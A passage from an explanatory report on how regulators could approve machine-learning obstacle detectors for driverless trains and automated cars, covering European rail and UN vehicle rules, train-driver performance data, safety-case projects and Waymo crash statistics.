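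Despite the word "globally", STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) limits how far a safety gain in one place can make up for a loss in another. Applicants may not count the road accidents they prevent by attracting people out of their cars. Nor may they offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as hitting a pedestrian. A camera that is better than drivers at spotting people but worse at spotting fallen rocks could therefore save lives on average and still fail the GAME test, because a rock can derail a train.

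STRMTG accepts the same three kinds of proof as the European regulation. It prefers recognised rules where they exist and expects an explicit risk analysis for innovations that have no reference system. It considers a purely numerical argument unsuitable for a whole transport system but possibly the best choice for a single function, such as obstacle detection.

### Why driverless metros needed no learning

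Railways classify automation by grade (GoA), and Fraunhofer IKS's *safe.trAIn* explains the higher grades. At GoA2, the train drives itself between stops, but a driver starts it and operates the doors. At GoA3, an attendant travels on board instead of a driver. At GoA4, nobody on board drives, although a control centre can intervene.

Driverless metros run on isolated tracks, where physical barriers keep out people and other obstacles. The trains therefore don't need a computer trained to recognise a person on the track, and conventional signalling can set how far and how fast they may go.

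Barriers along thousands of kilometres of main line are impractical. Wasle notes that people, animals and objects can enter open track more easily, which makes safe automation harder. Cars also cross the track at level crossings. Signalling still keeps trains apart, so the camera only has to detect what the signalling cannot. But these hazards vary too much for conventional programs to handle, which makes learned components attractive.

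### No code of practice for a learned detector

The first legal route needs a recognised set of rules, and the obvious candidate is the software standard. EN 50128 covered AI only as a way to correct faults in a running program, and rated it "not recommended" from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Its successor, EN 50716, extends that rating to AI and machine learning in general. Developers may still use such a technique if they justify it, but the standard contains no accepted method for justifying it. At Basic Integrity, EN 50716 makes no recommendation for or against these techniques, according to CENELEC.

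In its draft amendment of April 2026, CENELEC seeks to clarify that the table with these ratings mainly covers the design of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. A developer could therefore use AI to help write or test software without contradicting the table. The drafters did not change the technical requirements because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical work are still immature. CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027, so the first route will probably stay closed to learned obstacle detectors for some time.

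### What the numerical targets would require

Suppose that a person is on the track ahead of a given train once in 10,000 operating hours, and that the train would kill them if its detector missed them. To stay within 10⁻⁷ per hour, the detector may miss no more than one person in 1,000. By the rule of 3/*p*, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. That is expensive but much more feasible than billions of hours of running.

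The 2015 amendment requires the company to meet the numerical target and also to control systematic faults through processes defined in "commonly acknowledged relevant standards". A trained network's errors are systematic, and the relevant standard does not recommend using such networks. The third route therefore lacks the same standard as the first.

The amendment also allows a less demanding target if the company can show that this would maintain the country's existing level of safety. To show this for obstacle detection, the company would again have to find out how safe drivers are.

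### The driver as a reference system

In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue that a driver can serve as the reference system. They work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), part of the federal railway authority, but their paper is not an official position.

This reading seems reasonable. The regulation excludes people from its definition of a "technical system", but its broader term "system" also covers operational parts of the railway. It requires only similar functions and interfaces, so the camera doesn't have to do everything a driver does. Engineers can compare one function at a time, assessing obstacle detection separately from signal reading, which was the task in the conformal prediction experiments.

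The choice of sensor affects how a company can show equal safety. Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that an ordinary colour camera is similar to the human eye. A company that uses a different kind of sensor has to use another reference system or one of the other two methods. A laser scanner might detect people in the dark far better than a driver, yet be harder to justify under this rule.

### How far ahead drivers can see

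Tagiew and Balaji collected published measurements of how far away drivers notice objects. The last column below adds the highest speed from which a train could stop in that distance, if it brakes at 0.7 m/s² with no delay.

| Object | Evidence | Median distance when noticed | Highest speed for stopping in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | German field experiments | 400 m | 85 km/h |
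| Car, by day | German field experiments | 300 m | 74 km/h |
| Person, by day | German field experiments | 240 m | 66 km/h |
| Person or car, at night | German field experiments | Under 60 m | Under 33 km/h |
| Tree on the track | Japanese accident statistics | 60 m | 33 km/h |
| Fallen rock | Japanese accident statistics | 30 m | 23 km/h |

The accident statistics give much shorter distances than the experiments, probably partly because the statistics cover only cases that ended badly, while drivers in experiments know that something may appear. An ordinary driver's performance on an ordinary day may lie between the two.

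At 160 km/h, a driver who notices a person 240 metres ahead and brakes at once will still hit them at about 146 km/h. The horn is more useful, since it gives the person nearly six seconds to move.

Drivers therefore prevent few collisions. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of accidents in an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. It estimated that drivers can avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions.

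This makes the driver a surprisingly low benchmark. The evidence is also hard to use because the regulation requires similar operating and environmental conditions, and nobody can check that for an unnamed region.

### ATO-Risk and ATO-Sense

DZSF funded two projects to get better figures. One of them, ATO-Risk, tabulated how likely drivers are to make errors in various cases of obstacle detection. It used human reliability analysis, which derives such figures theoretically. Tagiew and Balaji describe this as the least realistic method. Accident records would be the most realistic source, but railway operators rarely publish them.

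ATO-Sense directly measured drivers' reactions to obstacles in two simulators. The Technical University of Berlin tested 18 qualified drivers and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested 25. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside straight track about 800 metres ahead. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw a cube. DZSF has published the 711 recorded reactions as an open dataset, *Train Driver Performance Measurements in Simulator from ATO-Sense Project (ATOSenseData)*.

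Neither the project report nor the cleaned data includes the number a safety engineer most needs, which is how many cubes the drivers failed to notice. According to the route descriptions, there were 17 cubes for each Berlin driver and 18 for each DLR driver, or 756 in all, and 45 of these have no recorded reaction. If drivers missed all 45, they overlooked at most about 6% of the cubes. The true share is probably lower, because the number of missing reactions in DLR's data is mostly the same for every type of cube on a route, which suggests that the data from whole runs were lost.

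The task was also easier in the DLR simulator than in the Berlin one. In reality, a 90-centimetre cube 800 metres away spans about 3.9 minutes of arc. It spanned 3.8 in the Berlin simulator but 6.7 at DLR, the size it would really appear at about 460 metres. Pooling the results would therefore overstate how well drivers perform at long range.

The drivers had also been told to expect cubes, and sounding the horn had no downside for them. On a real line, months may pass without an obstacle. *Train Driver Visual Performance*, which models the reaction times, cautions that a simulator does not fully reproduce real driving. A company that bases its target on ATO-Sense would probably hold its camera to a higher standard than the law requires, which is safer than setting the target too low.

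### A comparison could need only hundreds of tests

If the benchmark is the share of collisions avoided, a test could be short. Suppose engineers stage 100 encounters that reflect the obstacles and conditions in the accident records, and the automatic train avoids 60 of the collisions. They could then be 95% confident that its true rate is above 50%, which is well above the upper end of the drivers' interval, 40%.

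Choosing which encounters to test is the hard part. DLR's *ATO application scenarios* proposes testing trains on set scenarios, because engineers can no longer prove the safety of such systems by fully analysing how they work. But a good average could hide a type of obstacle that the detector always misses, and the whole fleet would share that blind spot, whereas a human driver's affects only one train. The European regulation treats risks hazard by hazard, so an assessor could reasonably ask for separate results for people, vehicles, trees and rocks. That multiplies the number of tests, though the total probably stays in the hundreds or low thousands.

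The comparison also has to include false alarms, since a detector that always triggered the brakes would avoid more collisions than any driver. Tagiew and Balaji don't give the rate at which drivers react when there is no obstacle.

### What safe.trAIn could not show

The German project safe.trAIn made the most direct attempt to argue that a learned obstacle detector is safe. According to DIN's *safe.trAIn*, the project ran from January 2022 to March 2025, designed a driverless (GoA4) regional train and tested it in a virtual environment.

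*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes the argument. The team listed 22 concerns specific to AI, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. It broke each relevant concern into smaller goals for this train, set a measurable requirement for each goal where possible, and chose a stage of development at which to check it. If the evidence met every requirement, the detector would count as safe enough.

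For many of the concerns, the team found suitable methods. It could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four:

- **Synthetic data.** Researchers can measure some differences between synthetic and real images, but the team knew of no publication that showed the problem was sufficiently under control.
- **Corner cases.** The team lacked a way to find the unusual situations within the operational design domain, and a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar ones in service.
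- **Uncertainty.** The project did not work on this.
- **Data drift.** Monitors for gradual changes in the input exist, but nobody had applied them to this train.

These gaps affect the conditions in which a detector is most likely to fail, so the methods that did work cannot make up for them. The project was also too quick to assume that obstacles would not change much because people will not evolve during a train's lifetime. Trains last for decades, and people may wear, ride and carry things that did not exist when engineers collected the images.

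Zeller and Schnitzer do not claim that such lists are complete, and they acknowledge that experts have to judge many of the thresholds. The argument is still useful to an assessor because it shows which parts lack evidence.

### Driverless trains without learned safety functions

A second German project, AutomatedTrain, avoided the problem by designing its safety functions not to rely on AI. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025) gives current standards as the reason. The train moves between depot and station without passengers, at no more than 40 km/h, on routes without level crossings. The European signalling system ETCS prevents collisions with other trains.

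The obstacle detector checks its sensor data against a digital map and treats every object on the track alike, without classifying it. It sounds the horn or brakes depending on the zone the object is in. After an automatic stop, the control centre decides what to do, because a person can currently judge the situation more reliably and quickly. At 40 km/h, the train needs less than 90 metres to stop at the braking rate assumed above, so the sensors don't have to detect objects far ahead.

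The project received about €42 million in federal funding, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain InnoTrans Handbook* (2026). It presented its Siemens train at Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026 (Railvolution, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, 2026). The train had prepared itself, driven from the depot to its first station and reacted to obstacles. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* describes this as groundwork for later approval.

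A successor project, RemODtrAIn, uses AI again. Siemens and its partners are equipping an ICE 4 high-speed train for remote control in depots and developing AI-supported obstacle detection.

### Prototypes in France and elsewhere in Europe

The French national railway, SNCF, built its prototypes with Alstom, Altran, Apsys, Hitachi Rail and the research institute Railenium. Global Railway Review's *SNCF runs first semi-autonomous train on the French national rail network* reports that a locomotive accelerated and braked automatically in real operating conditions. RailTech identifies the prototypes as a BB 27000 freight locomotive and a Regio 2N passenger train, both at GoA2. According to Railway News' *Autonomous Trains*, a test under a driver's supervision showed that such a train could use the existing infrastructure. These results concern speed control, and a driver still watched the track.

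SNCF's later plans resemble the German ones. *Simulation ATO GoA2* (Thibault, 2025) shows GoA4 for the trip from depot to station and GoA2 in commercial service.

Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research partnership, has gone further with its R2DATO project. The partnership's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) describes a field trial in which a converted Dutch passenger train used GoA4 technology to park. Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026) demonstrated GoA3 and GoA4 functions on a working regional line in Czechia, with obstacle perception, precise positioning and remote control. A working line is closer to the hard case than a depot, but a demonstration does not establish a failure rate. In October 2025, the Dutch infrastructure manager ProRail began a year of freight tests at GoA2 and GoA4, without commercial cargo, according to RailMarket's *ProRail begins one-year autonomous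 freight train testing on Betuweroute*.

Commercial orders have begun too. Copenhagen's suburban railway has ordered 226 GoA4 trains and aims for full driverless operation in 2033 (*Siemens, Stadler Confirm €3B Copenhagen S-Bane GoA4 Train Deal*, Railway News, 2026). None of these projects has reported that an authority approved a learned component for a safety function on a main line.

### Does it help that a train can stop?

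Supporters of automation often say that rail is easier than aviation because a train can stop. This helps when the system detects its own failure. If the camera stops working, the train can brake while the signalling protects it from the train behind.

It helps much less with an obstacle. To stop in time from 160 km/h, the detector would need to recognise a person from 1.4 kilometres away, almost six times as far as the drivers did in the German experiments. Even a perfect detector cannot see round a curve or through a bridge. The advantage is greatest at low speed, which helps explain why so many of the projects begin in depots.

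Stopping a train unnecessarily also causes delays. Suppose a detector examines ten images a second and wrongly triggers the brakes once in a million images, or once every 28 hours of running. A fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 15 hours a day, would make about 540 false stops a day. If each stop lasted ten minutes, the fleet would lose 90 hours a day, not counting delays to the trains behind. Hard braking can also injure standing passengers.

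Engineers can reduce the harm from false alarms by matching the train's response to the strength of the evidence. A needless blast of the horn does little harm, so a train can sound it at the first sign of an object and brake only when the detection is more certain. But a fast train that braked for every object, as AutomatedTrain does in the depot, would stop for plastic bags. To avoid this, the train has to distinguish a bag from a child, and engineers want a learned component for this task.

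## What carries over to road vehicles

A car in a city encounters plastic bags and children every day, and no signalling system keeps other vehicles out of its path. Even so, companies already carry passengers in driverless cars that rely on learned components to detect what is around them. Road law made this possible sooner than aviation law did, partly because it leaves more room to argue about how safe a vehicle must be.

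### Absence of unreasonable risk

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral views make it unacceptable in its context, and the definition sets no numerical threshold. US law uses the same idea. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, points out that the regulator mostly decides what is unreasonable when it investigates defects, after the cars are on the road.

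Aviation rules set a maximum rate for each kind of failure, and rail rules let a company compare a new system with an existing one. The United Nations' new rules for automated driving add a comparison for road vehicles, requiring a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This driver is hypothetical, so researchers can't test one in a simulator as they can with real train drivers. The average motorist is a poor substitute because the average includes drunk drivers, and drunk-driving crashes account for about 30% of US road deaths.

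GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed clarification under which manufacturers would explain how they define the human driver used as a benchmark, and no method would count as better than another. Two companies could therefore pass against different benchmarks. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria instead. In its December 2024 survey, 68% of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones. If "unreasonable" risk depends on what society accepts, matching human drivers may not be enough.

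The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggests an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 miles an hour. The EU figure equals aviation's limit on fatal accidents from all of an airliner's systems together, but it counts deaths rather than accidents, and one air accident can kill hundreds. Aviation divides its limit among about 100 failure conditions, whereas failure to detect people could account for much of a driverless car's total.

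### Faults, surprises and trained models

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how easily people could control it. Together, these ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest. Hazards in a driverless car are usually rated hard to control because nobody is there to brake. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) notes that the standard also requires a safety case.

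A network can miss a pedestrian even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm and sorts driving scenarios into four groups.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car stops | Low sun hides a person, and developers have seen it happen |
| **Unknown** | An unusual vehicle that nobody tested, but that the car handles well | A person in a costume that nobody tested and the network does not recognise |

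Developers deal with known hazards by improving the system or restricting its operational design domain. They look for unknown ones by driving and simulating. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical result, gives the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind. If a log of *N* independent encounters contains *n*₁ kinds that occurred exactly once, that chance is about *n*₁/*N*. With 500 such kinds in 10 million encounters, it is one in 20,000. The estimate does not show which of the new kinds are dangerous, and it depends on how finely engineers divide encounters into kinds.

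Tambon and colleagues criticised the preliminary version of ISO 21448 for lacking strict criteria for problems such as unfamiliar inputs. ISO/PAS 8800:2024, published later, extends ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to AI components. It covers the components' requirements, data sets, testing, monitoring in service and safety argument, which makes it the nearest road equivalent of learning assurance. But it is a preliminary form of standard, and it does not specify how accurate a pedestrian detector must be.

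UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists topics that the case must address, including machine learning, but leaves others to set the criteria for passing.

### Who checks the evidence

In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. For automated driving, the European Commission requires documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life. Approval authorities, or the technical services working for them, assess the driving system under an amendment now in force, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026).

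American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order a recall afterwards. As of May 2026, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary. Some states require permits, but no federal body has to accept evidence about a learned component before a company puts it on the road.

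The DEEL white paper by Delseny and colleagues could cover cars only because it uses "certification" in a broad sense that does not always involve an external authority. For aircraft and trains, certification requires such an authority, so self-certification does not count. Consumer Reports warns that, without independent assessment, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. In rail, the independent assessor prevents this.

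### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two closely matched texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, including EU members, Japan and the United Kingdom, and binds those that apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) estimated that it would take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure is slower. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States has no such deadline. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that signed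 the underlying agreement should start the process of adopting the template, but may decline with written reasons. NHTSA is meanwhile updating its voluntary guidance, and comments are open until July 2027.

Both texts cover systems that do all the driving within a stated domain, including those that hand control back to a person. The manufacturer has to submit a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians at night, supported by an argument about what its sensors can detect and evidence from tests. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, explains that the evidence must combine simulation, track tests and real driving, because no single method is sufficient. The manufacturer also needs:

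- an audited safety management system for the whole life of the product;
- proof that its simulators and other test environments are credible;
- a recorder in each vehicle for safety-relevant data;
- continuous monitoring in service, with reports of serious incidents to the authorities.

The rules set few fixed tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a co-chair of the drafting group saying that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on "pass/fail criteria". This suits a technology that is still changing, but it relies heavily on the assessor's judgement. In September, the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. The forum plans to adopt interpretation guidance in March 2027.

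The rules also leave much of the AI-specific work for later. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a paper for an October 2026 meeting in which Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, where one model does everything from perception to decisions. The model's decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. A second phase of work, with proposals due by January 2029, will consider whether such systems need their own requirements. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology.

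### Specification, failure rate and robustness

The methods for specifying a learned function transfer only partly to roads. A robotaxi company can define its operational design domain by streets, speeds and weather, much as LARD defines a landing cone. But no comparably short list of variables describes a busy street. Six numbers give an aircraft's position and orientation relative to a runway, and fences and air traffic control keep most other things off the runway.

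Other road users also react to the car. If it leaves large gaps, drivers will cut in more often, so recordings of human driving do not show the situations that the car itself will create. Retraining the car's planning model can therefore make its earlier test data less representative, even if the roads have not changed. The runway data do not have this problem, because a runway does not react to the aircraft.

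The failure-rate arithmetic and conformal prediction both transfer without change. A margin calibrated on 1,000 pedestrians works the same way as one calibrated on 1,000 railway signals, provided the pedestrians resemble those the car will meet. Calibration data is faster to collect on roads, since a large fleet could photograph 1,000 pedestrians in the rain in a single evening, whereas a railway might need years to photograph that many people on its track. Someone still has to label the pictures, including the people the detector missed.

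Formal verifiers also work on road images, but on the road-sign problems in the 2026 competition they found faults and never proved that there were none. Global robustness is also harder to achieve on roads, because anyone can tamper with a sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier misread it in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. A proof that a classifier tolerates tiny changes to every pixel does not cover stickers, which change a few pixels by a large amount.

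### Explanations, fallbacks and hardware

Engineers can use attribution maps and influence functions on a car's network as they would on an aircraft's. Explanations for the user transfer badly, because car owners, unlike pilots, do not train to take over. Under the UN's earlier regulation on automated lane keeping, a driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, during which a car at 130 km/h covers 360 metres. A driver who was watching a film needs most of that time to look at the road, which leaves even less time for an explanation than in a cockpit.

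Five parties to the UN talks, including Canada and the Netherlands, now want clearer rules for when a car asks a person to take over. They propose that the warnings should escalate if the person does not respond, and that the car should keep control until the person takes over or bring itself to a safe state. For a car with no driver, explanations matter mainly to engineers and investigators, and the recorder has to keep the camera images for them.

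Run-time monitors also carry over to cars, which can stop as a fallback, unlike aircraft in flight. But stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, and even pulling over can be. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. This manoeuvre was meant to make the situation safe, but it added to her injuries because the car's software had misclassified the collision. A system that triggers a fallback therefore needs enough information about the surroundings to choose the right one.

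The runway geometry check has no direct equivalent for pedestrians, whose shape and position nobody knows in advance. Developers can instead check cameras against radar and laser scanners, if the price of the car allows it. Many cars can also switch to their fallback at the same time. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions. The company said its cars could cross junctions where the lights were out but sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation, and that too many requests had arrived at once.

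Techniques for reproducing a trained model exactly on another processor should work equally well in cars, but the economics differ. Spending €50 million on assurance adds €50 to the cost of each of a million cars, but €50,000 to each of 1,000 aircraft. A processor that costs €500 more, however, adds €500 million to the total cost of the million cars. Car makers therefore have good reason to invest in evidence and little reason to buy a second computer for each car. They also use the fast parallel chips whose timing is hardest to bound, so the aviation work on predictable code for those chips may be at least as useful to them as to Airbus.

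### Eleven billion miles

Road transport has service data from large numbers of driverless vehicles, a kind of evidence that aviation lacks. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how much of this data would be needed to demonstrate safety. It used a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and assumed a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

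| What the test has to show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than the benchmark, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate below the benchmark, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

All three rows assume 95% confidence, and the last also assumes an 80% chance that the test succeeds. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars were safe by test driving alone before selling them, and would need other methods as well.

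The time needed has since fallen because fleets have grown. A fleet of 2,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would cover 275 million miles in two and a half years. But the distance is the same, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would be expected to kill three people while covering it.

### What the driverless fleets have shown

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so the data on them are already informative. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and its mileage from the company. They matched the human figures by vehicle and road type, and counted crashes regardless of fault.

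Waymo had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, which were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common. Crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse were 85% rarer, but that estimate is based on only a few events.

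The researchers work for Waymo. They adjusted the crash figures for human drivers because people do not report every crash to the police, and they assumed that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without the adjustment, the gain at junctions would fall from 96% to about 94%, so the adjustment cannot explain the result.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, found that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. They also had far fewer claims than recent human-driven cars with modern safety equipment, which weakens the objection that Waymo's results are due simply to its newer fleet.

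Other criticisms are harder to answer. The benchmark is the actual population of drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas the UN rules refer to a competent and careful driver. The data come from a few American cities, mostly with mild weather. They also cover only one company's cars, with their particular sensors, maps and remote staff, so they are weak evidence about a rival whose cars have only cameras. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles, so deaths could not be compared.

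Outsiders can repeat such comparisons only if companies publish their mileage. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require this, because crash counts alone cannot show whether a system is safe. NHTSA has instead sought to renew its crash-reporting scheme with lighter requirements and more focus on safety-critical information.

### Can service data replace assurance of the network?

The case for replacing formal proofs with service data is stronger than aviation engineers might like. Service data do not depend on a simulator or a list of scenarios, and they include every interaction between the network, the monitor and the road. If a fleet has a much lower injury rate than human drivers over tens of millions of miles, an assessor learns more from that than from a proof that the network tolerates pixel noise.

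But the first car needs approval before any such data exist, so the initial argument has to rest on other evidence. The data also cover the whole vehicle rather than its individual components. A car could have a good record despite a weak pedestrian detector because its laser scanner detects the pedestrians that the detector misses. The weakness would appear if the manufacturer removed the scanner to save money.

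Aircraft still fly too few hours for service data to support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour within a practical time. That rate requires three billion failure-free hours. If all of the world's airliners, about 30,000, carried the same component for 3,000 hours a year each, they would take 33 years to reach that total. The same fleet would need less than two days to support the 10⁻⁵ target for a level C function, so service data could help a great deal there once the authority has allowed the component to fly.

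Software updates are the biggest problem for the road argument. Mileage is evidence only about the software version that drove it, and a company may replace the network several times a year. If the fleet of 2,000 cars gets a new version every month, each version drives about 9 million miles. Even with no deaths, those miles show only that the death rate is below one per 3 million miles, a limit 30 times higher than the human benchmark. Ordinary injuries are frequent enough to expose a bad version within weeks, but a rare, deadly fault could go undetected until the next update, which might remove it or carry it over.

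An update also puts any mistake it contains in every car at once. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup at an odd angle, and both cars predicted the pickup's path wrongly. Shared software also let Waymo correct the error across the whole fleet.

Manufacturers could count old mileage towards a new version if they showed that little had changed. For conventional code, they can trace which functions a change affects. Retraining a model may alter every weight, so they have to compare behaviour instead, for example by running both versions on the same recorded drives and examining every case where their outputs differ. Releasing the new version to a few cars first limits the harm from anything the comparison misses.

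The Netherlands has proposed that regulators audit a manufacturer's process for managing data, training and changes, partly to avoid re-approving each model update. This would make frequent updates practical, but a good process is only weak evidence that the network it produces works well. It would be safer to also check each new version with tests that the manufacturer cannot see in advance.

Near misses could shorten the wait for evidence, because they are more common than crashes. The European Commission presented UN experts with a study of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as riskier than normal driving about 88% of the time. The measure is useful for spotting a software version that has started to follow too closely. It is unknown whether it predicts deaths in driverless cars, because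 a computer that reacts faster than a person may be able to follow more closely at the same risk.
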